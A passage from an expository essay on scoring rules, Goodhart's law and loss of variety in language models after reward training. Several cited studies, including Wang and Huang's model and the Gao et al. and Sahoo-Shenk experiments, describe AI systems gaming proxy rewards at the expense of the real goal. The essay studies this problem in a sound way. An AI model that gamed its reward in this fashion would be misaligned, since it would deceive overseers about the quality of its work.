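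Green and colleagues measured marginal realism with the Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the average gap between forecasts and outcomes after sorting both from lowest to highest, so it does not depend on which forecast belongs to which case. The distance is 4 cm for the survey's filled-in averages.

Single-valued forecasts of all steps at once had the lowest MSE in 60% of comparisons, and the means of flows that also forecast all steps at once had the lowest in another 19%. Single random draws from those flows never had the lowest MSE, but they were the most realistic in 49% of comparisons. Reporting a draw instead of the mean therefore made the same model's forecasts more realistic but increased their MSE.

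In each comparison, Green and colleagues then looked for a more realistic model among those with an MSE within 5% of the lowest. They report a median improvement in realism of 17.3%. Their success rate, the share of comparisons in which realism improved by a larger percentage than MSE increased, had a median of only 30.6% across the benchmarks.

The median gains must describe only the comparisons in which a more realistic alternative was available. MSE increases by at most 5%, so any gain above 5% is a success. If the median gain of 17.3% covered all comparisons, the success rate would be at least 50%, which is higher than reported. One traffic benchmark has a median gain of 27.7% but a success rate of 13.2%. In most comparisons, no alternative improved realism enough to justify the increase in MSE.

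That is partly because there were few candidates. Green and colleagues repeated the analysis on five data sets with a wider range of models, including several modern neural networks. Between 67% and 94% of comparisons then had a gain above 5%, and median gains were between about 9% and 17%. With Chronos, a large pretrained forecasting model from Amazon, success rates ranged from 32% for exchange rates to 92% for air quality in Beijing.

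### The tolerance band and the objection about noise

Green and colleagues recommend finding the lowest MSE that any model achieves on validation data (data not used for training), keeping every model whose MSE is within a chosen tolerance of that minimum, and picking the most realistic of these. The tolerance should be near zero if even small errors matter, but it can be larger if people will use the forecasts for simulations, planning or stress tests.

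One possible objection is that a forecaster can make the marginal distribution of predictions more realistic by adding noise. The example of normally distributed outcomes shows how far this is true. The table shows the effect of raising the best prediction's MSE by the full 5%, either by adding random noise or by stretching every prediction away from the mean.

| Correlation of the best prediction with the outcome | Gain in realism from noise | Gain in realism from stretching |
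|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.6% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 39% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 27% |

Pure noise meets the success criterion in every row, because it produces a gain above 5%. The criterion is therefore easy to meet, and meeting it does not show that a model has learned more about the future. Noise alone could produce a gain of 17.3% only if the best prediction were almost useless, with a correlation below 0.1. Stretching produces larger gains but also adds no information.

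Noise can be useful in this example, because adding the right amount to the best prediction turns it into a correct random draw. But outcomes copied from unrelated cases score just as perfectly as these draws on the Wasserstein-1 distance.

Green and colleagues acknowledge that marginal realism is a weak requirement, and recommend also checking the calibration and width of probabilistic forecasts. On five data sets, they compared the 80% prediction intervals of the most realistic model in the band with those of the lowest-MSE model. The more realistic model's intervals typically contained the outcome at least as reliably. They were wider by a median of 26% for exchange rates, but the median width hardly changed on the other data sets, so indiscriminate widening does not explain most of the gains.

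Other results support the critic's view. When Green and colleagues measured realism in four ways that compare whole sequences, the median gains fell to between 7% and 11% and the success rates to between 4% and 19%. Models that take their own output as input were the most realistic in 39% of comparisons, but some of their variability may be accumulated error, as it apparently was in FengWu's 15-day weather forecasts. The tolerance band is a reasonable way to choose between existing single-valued models. If a model can produce a distribution, a proper score is better because it directly penalises useless noise.

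### Choosing a score and checking the result

The first step is to name the use, because it determines what the model should report and how to score it.

| Use | What to report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting one jacket, when the loss grows with the square of the error | Mean | Squared error |
| Ordering bread, when a missing loaf costs nine times as much as an unsold one | The amount that demand stays below 90% of the time | Quantile score, which penalises a shortfall nine times as heavily as an excess |
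| Deciding whether to close a road that floods above a known level | Probability of exceeding that level | Brier score or log loss |
| Counting unusually tall people | Distribution or random draws for each person | CRPS or log loss, perhaps weighted towards the tail |
| Estimating regional totals or relationships between variables | Random draws of all the quantities together | Energy score, alongside the variogram score |

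The second step is to train or select the model on that score, corrected for ensemble size if the model generates only a few samples.

The third step is to check the properties that matter on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training or selection. A hospital that fills in missing heights to decide how many extra-long beds to buy could set aside some people whose heights it knows and draw a height for each of them. It should then compare the drawn heights with the real ones on their standard deviation, the share of people tall enough to need a longer bed, and the correlations of height with sex and age.

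If the draws have the right standard deviation, their correlations with sex and age can help identify a remaining fault. Someone has probably stretched the predictions if the correlations are too strong. If they are too weak, the model is using random noise to produce variation that it should have predicted from sex and age.

The hospital should not train the model on these checks or keep adjusting it until it passes them. Each check covers one property, and an analyst can satisfy it without improving anything else. For example, multiplying every prediction by a constant corrects the standard deviation. If the model fails a check, the analyst should look for the cause in the model, the score or the data, then repeat the checks on people who were not in the first test.

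## Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law

Minimising squared error improves the score but removes real variation from the predictions. Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law depends on how broadly one defines the law. Manheim and Garrabrant count any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. The lost variation fits their general definition, but only the causal mechanism comes close to describing it.

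### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing cases with high scores partly selects for luck. In the earlier example of noisy school scores, a school that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. A ministry that picks the top scorers will get schools that are worse than their scores suggest, though still better than the average school. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

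The predictions would lose spread even without noise in the score, because an analyst who knew the exact expected MSE of every possible set of predictions would still choose the conditional means. The usual correction for the regressional kind of Goodhart's law causes the same loss. The ministry can correct for luck by halving every score, but the halved scores are conditional means, so they vary less than true quality does.

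The extremal kind occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The proxy may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship itself may change. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant up to some level and the proxy plus a different constant above it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a link between measured wind speed and damage that held in ordinary weather fails in a hurricane.

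This does not happen in the twelve-person survey, where the people with missing heights are exactly like those who answered. The problem also does not start at a particular level of MSE, since the best predictions vary too little whether the correlation is 0.5 or 0.9.

The adversarial kind of Goodhart's law requires an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's, and the survey has no such agent. In the simple model, the agent raises the metric by increasing some other factor that affects it, without serving the regulator's goal. For example, in a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

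In the remaining kind, the causal one, acting on a system changes the relationship that someone hoped to exploit. A company that uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Sometimes the goal and the metric are linked by a shared cause, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of two school tests with correlated scores. If a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, this changes one of the reasons the same pupils do well on both tests, and the scores are likely to be less correlated afterwards. This can happen without noise, and even when the teacher understands the relationship perfectly.

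With squared error, the shared cause is skill, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Better information raises skill, which lowers the MSE and increases the spread of the best predictions. Once an analyst has fully used the available information, skill can't rise further, and the MSE can fall only if the spread changes. In the simplest shared-cause model, the goal and the metric are unrelated when the shared cause is held fixed, but here lowering the MSE at fixed skill moves the predictions away from the goal.

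### When a lower score means less spread

An earlier section derived the formula MSE = (*s* − *r*)² + (1 − *r*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the predictions, *r* is their correlation with the outcomes, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The table applies this formula to models of increasing skill.

| Correlation with outcomes | Spread that gives the lowest MSE | Lowest MSE | MSE with the full spread of 1 |
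|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Suppose researchers compare models, each with the spread that minimises MSE for its level of skill. As skill rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the MSE falls from 0.75 to 0.19 and the spread moves towards the true value of 1, so a low MSE looks like a sign of realistic variation.

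Suppose a developer has a model with a correlation of 0.8 and predictions that vary as much as reality. Cutting the spread from 1 to 0.8 makes the predictions less realistic but lowers the MSE from 0.40 to 0.36. Reducing the spread also improves the score at every other level of skill in the table.

Ranking models by MSE can select one whose predictions both correlate less well with the observations and vary too little. A model with a correlation of 0.78 and the spread that minimises its MSE has an MSE of 0.39. It ranks above a model with a correlation of 0.8 and the same spread as the observations, which has an MSE of 0.40.

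Shrinking the predictions is also often the easiest way to lower the MSE. To reduce it from 0.40 to 0.36 without reducing the spread, the developer would have to raise the correlation from 0.80 to 0.82, which might take new data or a better model. Multiplying every prediction by 0.8 gives the same reduction and takes one line of code. A training procedure that minimises MSE will use both methods to lower it as far as it can.

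*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference set does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target. The correlation describes outcomes that people happened to observe, but a decision-maker needs to know what each available choice would lead to. The paper adds that proxies need not become harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always hurt, because the result depends on the measure, the choices and the setting.

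### A misstated goal or a failed proxy

One can object that nothing failed, because predicting the mean minimises expected squared error and the analyst got the means exactly right. On this view, if the hospital also wanted the predictions to have a realistic range of heights, it should have included that in its request.

*goodhart as epistemologist*, the essay with the thermostat example, offers more support for this view. The number of infections is a very good measure of success in eliminating smallpox, however hard people work to reduce it. Central banks have mostly stopped targeting the quantity of money and now target inflation itself, which has its own problems but not the one Goodhart described. The essay also argues that what people call teaching to the test is "not testing for the outcomes you want". By that standard, contests that rank imputation methods by MSE use the wrong test.

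But most failures of proxies can be redescribed as misstated goals. One could say that the central banks of the 1970s also misstated their goal when they targeted the money supply. Like analysts who trust MSE, they relied on a link that had held until they acted on it.

The same essay therefore supports both readings, depending on how the prediction is used. MSE measures what a tailor cutting one jacket cares about, so it is like the thermostat's temperature, but for a hospital counting tall patients it is only a proxy, like the money supply.

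Reading the problem as a misstated goal suggests changing the score, while reading it as a proxy that failed under heavy optimisation may seem to suggest optimising less. For squared error, changing the score is the better remedy. Stopping early would not reliably restore the right variation, and it would have left the weather model GraphCast's maps even smoother. Changing the score is also possible here, because statisticians can state the goal exactly, as the true conditional distribution, and strictly proper scoring rules give the best expected score only to a forecast of that distribution. The failed-proxy reading explains how people chose the wrong score, but the misstated-goal reading is more useful for fixing the problem.

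Optimising a proxy does not always harm what the proxy leaves out. Suppose a proxy rises through 1, 2, 3 and 4 while one goal goes 1, 2, 2 and 1. A second goal, defined as twice the proxy minus the first goal, then goes 1, 2, 4 and 7. The proxy matches both goals at the start, but increasing it further harms the first and helps the second more than expected. This "reverse Goodhart" example is artificial, but it shows that whether a proxy fails depends on the particular goal and not just on the mismatch between the two.

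Minimising squared error can improve calibration even when nobody is targeting it. If predictions have been stretched away from the conditional means, shrinking them back removes variation but also makes them calibrated again.

### When the omitted property uses up resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study objectives that leave out something people want. They assume that people value several attributes of the world, that raising any attribute uses limited resources, and that a machine maximises a proxy containing only some of these attributes. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could raise the proxy further by taking resources from a missing attribute.

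Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5 and none can go below zero. If the system maximises only a proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total of all four attributes falls from 20 to 14.1.

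Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any given amount if some missing attribute can fall far enough. The proof requires the set of feasible states above each level of utility to be compact, which rules out states going to infinity without losing utility. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that every gain in one attribute requires a loss in another. In practice, a change that improves engagement might also improve well-being.

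Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion about an AI agent that cares partly about its score and partly about the designer's real goal. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, with diminishing returns to each, and the score covers only some of them. They prove that the agent puts no more effort into the omitted aspects than the designer would want, and generally less. The result applies a 1991 finding about employees, by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, to AI systems.

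For example, suppose two aspects of an answer matter equally and the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it. The designer would want effort split 50–50. If the score covers only one aspect and the agent gives equal weight to the score and the real goal, it puts 80% of its effort into the scored aspect and 20% into the other. Total quality is then about 5% lower than with an even split.

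Wang and Huang's theorem is the closest of the theorems to the idea that a score fails because it omits a property, but it does not quite describe squared error. In their model, the omitted property gets worse because limited effort goes to the measured ones instead. Realistic spread takes almost no effort to produce, since a computer can add random noise instantly. Minimising squared error reduces the spread because unpredictable variation raises the MSE, so unlimited data and computing power would not restore it.

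Wang and Huang conclude that no finite evaluation can escape this distortion, because any such evaluation covers fewer aspects than people care about. A good score for predictions is still possible, because a strictly proper score, though a single number, has its lowest expected value only when the predicted distribution is correct in every respect.

### Selecting on a noisy score

How badly a proxy can fail depends heavily on the kind of error in it. The simplest model treats the proxy as the sum of the goal and an independent error, and represents stronger optimisation by a higher selection threshold. This model describes the regressional form of Goodhart's law in the limit of strong optimisation.

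A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare very quickly, as with adult heights, and heavy-tailed if they remain fairly common, as with personal fortunes. The table shows why this difference matters when an employer chooses from a large pool of job applicants. Half the applicants have a quality of 0 and half have a quality of 10, but the employer sees only each applicant's quality plus an error. The light-tailed errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The heavy-tailed errors are always at least 1 and exceed any larger value *x* with probability 1/*x*².

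| Score needed for selection | Average quality with light-tailed errors | Average quality with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.1 |

With light-tailed errors, stricter selection keeps raising the average quality of those selected until nearly all of them are good applicants. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average rises at first but then loses that gain as selection gets stricter. To reach a score of 1,000, a good applicant needs an error of at least 990 and a bad one needs an error of at least 1,000. Under heavy tails, those errors are almost equally likely, so quality has almost no effect on who is selected. The average quality of those selected never falls below 5, because a good applicant always needs a smaller error than a bad one.

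Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential curve, and the goal has a finite average but no upper limit, the average goal among selected cases grows without limit as selection gets stricter. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, that average returns to its value without selection. This second outcome is called "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is no worse than not selecting. The theorem for this case requires a slightly stronger form of heavy tail, in which a large sum of two errors is almost always due to one huge error.

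El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how selective one can safely be when choosing cases by a proxy. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal over all cases, and the goal and errors are normally distributed, their rule of thumb allows selection down to about the top one in 50 billion before the correlation among the selected cases fades. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, choosing fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. A decision-maker therefore cannot determine how selective to be from a correlation calculated on ordinary cases.

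Independence between the goal and the error is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice, and that conditions which look sufficient to replace it often are not. For example, the goal could follow a standard normal distribution, with an error that is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed, and the proxy has no error in the cases where the goal is highest. Yet as the threshold rises, almost all the selected cases have a large error, and their average goal approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

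In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in two settings. In the case they call benign, the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. As the selection threshold rises, the correlation between goal and proxy among selected cases falls to zero, but the average goal keeps rising. For example, if the goal and error are uncorrelated and the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, cases above a very high threshold have an average goal of about 0.8 times the threshold.

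In their other setting, the goal can't be negative, and cases with a low goal tend to have the largest heavy-tailed errors. Strict selection then picks the cases with the lowest goal, and the average goal falls to its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the error tails are lighter, so heavier tails are not worse under every form of dependence between goal and error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case in which the goal falls without limit, because the errors have the thickest tails where the goal is most negative.

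### Theorems about very strong optimisation

A proxy can also fail without random error. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether testing can rule out disastrous objectives for an AI agent. They call a proxy catastrophic if maximising it with unlimited power drives true value to its lowest possible level, whatever the method of optimisation.

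One of their examples is an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, an agent that maximises the proxy will cause the crash.

Cross and colleagues prove that in a world with continuously varying states, a catastrophic proxy always exists, however closely the test requires it to match human values across most states. They build the proxy by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the state where true value is lowest. The spike can be so narrow that random testing almost never finds it, but a powerful optimiser does.

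Including every attribute people care about does not necessarily help either. A restaurant's AI agent might optimise for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, which its owners also value, but trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues consider outcomes where one attribute can rise only if another falls. They prove that, when the set of possible results is bounded, for each such outcome there is a proxy of this kind that leads to it, even if the outcome is as many meals as possible and no customer satisfaction.

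These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the more ordinary mistake of giving a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its example, an agent that reaches the real goal earns a large reward but must then wait a very long time in a state that earns little. The proxy also gives a twentieth of the large reward for each moment spent at the intermediate step. Staying there forever earns more on average, so the best policy under the proxy never pursues the real goal.

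Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe for a highly capable agent to pursue. The bound is the product of two factors, one that grows as safe outcomes become harder to find and another that grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about.

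Suppose the lowest acceptable value is 0.5, the corresponding value for pursuing an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to produce any particular outcome. The formula then requires at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is a small file. The requirement becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme figures, which Marklund and colleagues argue are realistic for open-ended tasks, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe plan might need millions or billions of alternatives.

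Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences are related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second theorem lets outcomes in the same group share a value, but still assumes that the groups are independent.

More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues also prove that some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the best uninformed behaviour even when there is very little information about people's preferences. This holds as long as some of the policies that look equally good without that information turn out better than others. A penalty for departing from the uninformed behaviour limits the optimisation. The theorem does not identify the right amount of optimisation in a real system.

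In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that this ignorance justifies a general limit on optimising AI systems. Developers can't write down what they really want, they argue, so developers can't know how a proxy's errors behave at the extremes or predict when further optimisation will become harmful. They also think active harm is a plausible default for AI systems meant to satisfy complex human preferences. The first argument is stronger than the second, because it is hard to say which outcome is the default when the tails are unknown, and the mathematical results they rely on cover only particular distributions.

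### Why squared error does limited damage

The conditional means have the lowest expected MSE, so a more powerful optimiser with the same information can't improve on them. At a correlation of 0.8, the spread of the predictions stops falling at 0.8 of the true spread. It falls to zero only when the available information doesn't help predict the outcome. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, the omitted attribute falls to its minimum.

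A thin spike of the kind Cross and colleagues describe also cannot take the optimiser far from the conditional means on average. If a model's expected MSE is within 0.01 of the minimum, the average squared gap between its predictions and the conditional means is at most 0.01. The model can therefore be badly wrong only in rare cases.

An analyst can also estimate the missing variance in advance from the MSE of the conditional means on held-out data. This variance cannot exceed the variance of the outcomes, and random draws restore it while increasing squared error by a known amount. An analyst cannot make a comparable calculation when nobody can write down the goal or observe the extreme errors.

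These limits apply to the predictions, not to the decisions people base on them. An engineer who treated weak predictions of river levels as a realistic record of floods would build a barrier far too low.

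## Loss of variety in language models trained on reward

A language model writes one word at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Developers usually train a model first to predict existing text and then to write answers that receive a high score. Each answer is usually scored on its own, so a model gets the highest possible average score by giving a single top-scoring answer every time.

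### Predicting text and maximising a reward

The first stage uses log loss, a strictly proper score, so the best possible model reproduces the true distribution of the text. If 60% of writers compare time to a river and 40% compare it to a thief, a model with the lowest expected log loss makes each comparison at the same rate. Developers also use log loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers to users' requests. Log loss doesn't narrow the distribution by itself, but a model trained on examples that lack variety will reproduce that lack of variety.

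The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often set the reward by checking whether the answer is right. For other requests, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. Using the reward model's scores as the reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

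Suppose the river metaphor receives a reward of 1.0 and the thief metaphor receives 1.1. A model that keeps the 60–40 mixture averages 1.04, while one that always writes about the thief averages 1.1. No mixture can do better, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. If both metaphors received 1.0, every mixture would have the same average, so maximising reward would not favour keeping variety or removing it.

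### The optimum under a penalty

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, π(*y*) the trained model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. The objective is then the average reward minus *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting one:

Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − *β* Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

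The best distribution is

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities equal the right-hand side divided by its total, *Z*, which makes them add up to 1. Solving this formula for *r*(*y*) and substituting it into the objective gives *β* log *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term is fixed, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective.

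In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) therefore describe penalised training as matching a target distribution. They argue that the target often has little variety, so even a perfect training algorithm would lose variety. The exponential causes this by turning a small difference in reward into a large ratio of probabilities. The table shows the share of the thief metaphor when the starting model uses it 40% of the time and the river metaphor has a reward of 1.0.

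| *β* | Thief earns 1.1 | Thief earns 1.0 | Thief earns 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 40% | 0.003% |

The gap of 0.1 may be noise. If the reward model's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, its scores for two equally good answers will differ by at least 0.1 about half the time. At a *β* of 0.01, a difference of that size determines which metaphor nearly every user sees.

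*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be too small to preserve much variety in practice. In the bottom left cell of the table, the river metaphor appears in about one answer in 15,000.

When two answers earn the same reward, the ratio between their shares stays the same as at the start, at every *β*. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that equal rewards are common when a program marks answers right or wrong. An unusual correct solution then stays rare relative to the usual one, and weakening the penalty doesn't change this.

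Differences in taste can have the same effect as noise. Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 60% of raters prefer the river, its reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the language model initially gives both answers equally often, training with a *β* of 1 reproduces the raters' 60–40 split, but with a *β* of 0.1 the model gives the majority's favourite 98% of the time.

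Training without a penalty has no such optimum to stop at. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, and not only to a lack of exploration. Under idealised training, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with time. If its rate of change equals the difference in their rewards, training for a time *t* gives the same distribution as a penalty with *β* = 1/*t*, so longer training acts like a weaker penalty.

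### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and heavily optimising for its reward can make answers worse as well as more alike. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained proxy reward models, most of them much smaller, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

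The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the results, unrelated to the penalty. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *β*, so optimisation against them did less harm.

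Simple independent noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because in Gao and colleagues' model of such noise the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score. They mostly attribute the fall to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, but optimisation produces answers far longer than any found there. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

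Because the experiment uses a gold model instead of people to judge answers, it leaves out the mistakes people make when judging. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

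A crude proxy can fail much faster. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for citations, legal jargon and length when it answered yes-or-no legal questions. The reward climbed steadily, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. A drop in the share of responses with a properly formatted answer, from 90% to 11%, accounts for the whole decline. The responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit (a token is a word or part of one), and the answer was supposed to come last. The limit may therefore have caused some of the collapse, but Sahoo and Shenk did not test a longer one.

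### Measuring the loss of variety

An accurate reward model would not prevent a loss of variety, because the objective has no term for how much the answers differ. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) looked for this loss in summaries of Reddit posts. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further training by RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

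After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Choosing the best of 16 summaries with a reward model did not reduce variety across posts on the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain that increase in similarity. RLHF also improved the summaries, including those of news articles, which were not in the training data.

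When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, variety fell further, and so did performance. If training had reached the penalised optimum, the larger penalty should have brought variety back towards that of the starting model. Training evidently doesn't always reach that optimum, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict how much variety a model will keep. In early tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful loss of variety, though they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

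In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 25 models, collecting 50 from each model for each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but mention shared training data and text written by other models as possibilities.

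These figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers, but only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs from the same model in Jiang and colleagues' study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answers from the same model are therefore more similar than this baseline, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

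Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. The original study described two clusters of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. Most answers therefore shared one idea, and the rest were spread over many rare alternatives. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, and the river is also an ancient human metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

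### The objective, the raters or the data

Jiang and colleagues tested whether reward models agree with people about equally good answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when the comparison included only answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues worry that training will favour one answer over others that people like just as much. Correlations usually fall when the range of quality narrows, so the drop alone doesn't show that reward models are unusually bad at such comparisons. But the exponential in the penalised optimum can magnify even small errors in how reward models score good answers relative to each other.

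The strongest evidence about the data comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The study followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Each version generated 16 answers to every request, across 15 kinds of task.

The Think version learned from reasoning written by two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much variety of meaning changed, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

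| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss. This is consistent with the theory, because the training examples came from only two models and covered a narrow range. Reward may have contributed indirectly, since one of the two models, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

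RL-Zero's result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. Its developers used no KL penalty, so the optimum would have little or no variety, but the training may have stopped far short of it. On primary-school mathematics, RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that changed accuracy so little may also have had little effect on variety.

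Think and Instruct finished with similar levels of variety, so Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when variety disappears but not how much remains at the end. This conclusion needs some caution because the two models are not independent. Instruct started from the version of Think that had already lost 62% of its variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, also reports that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variety, so the stage that seems responsible for the loss can depend on how variety is measured.

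### When less variety is better

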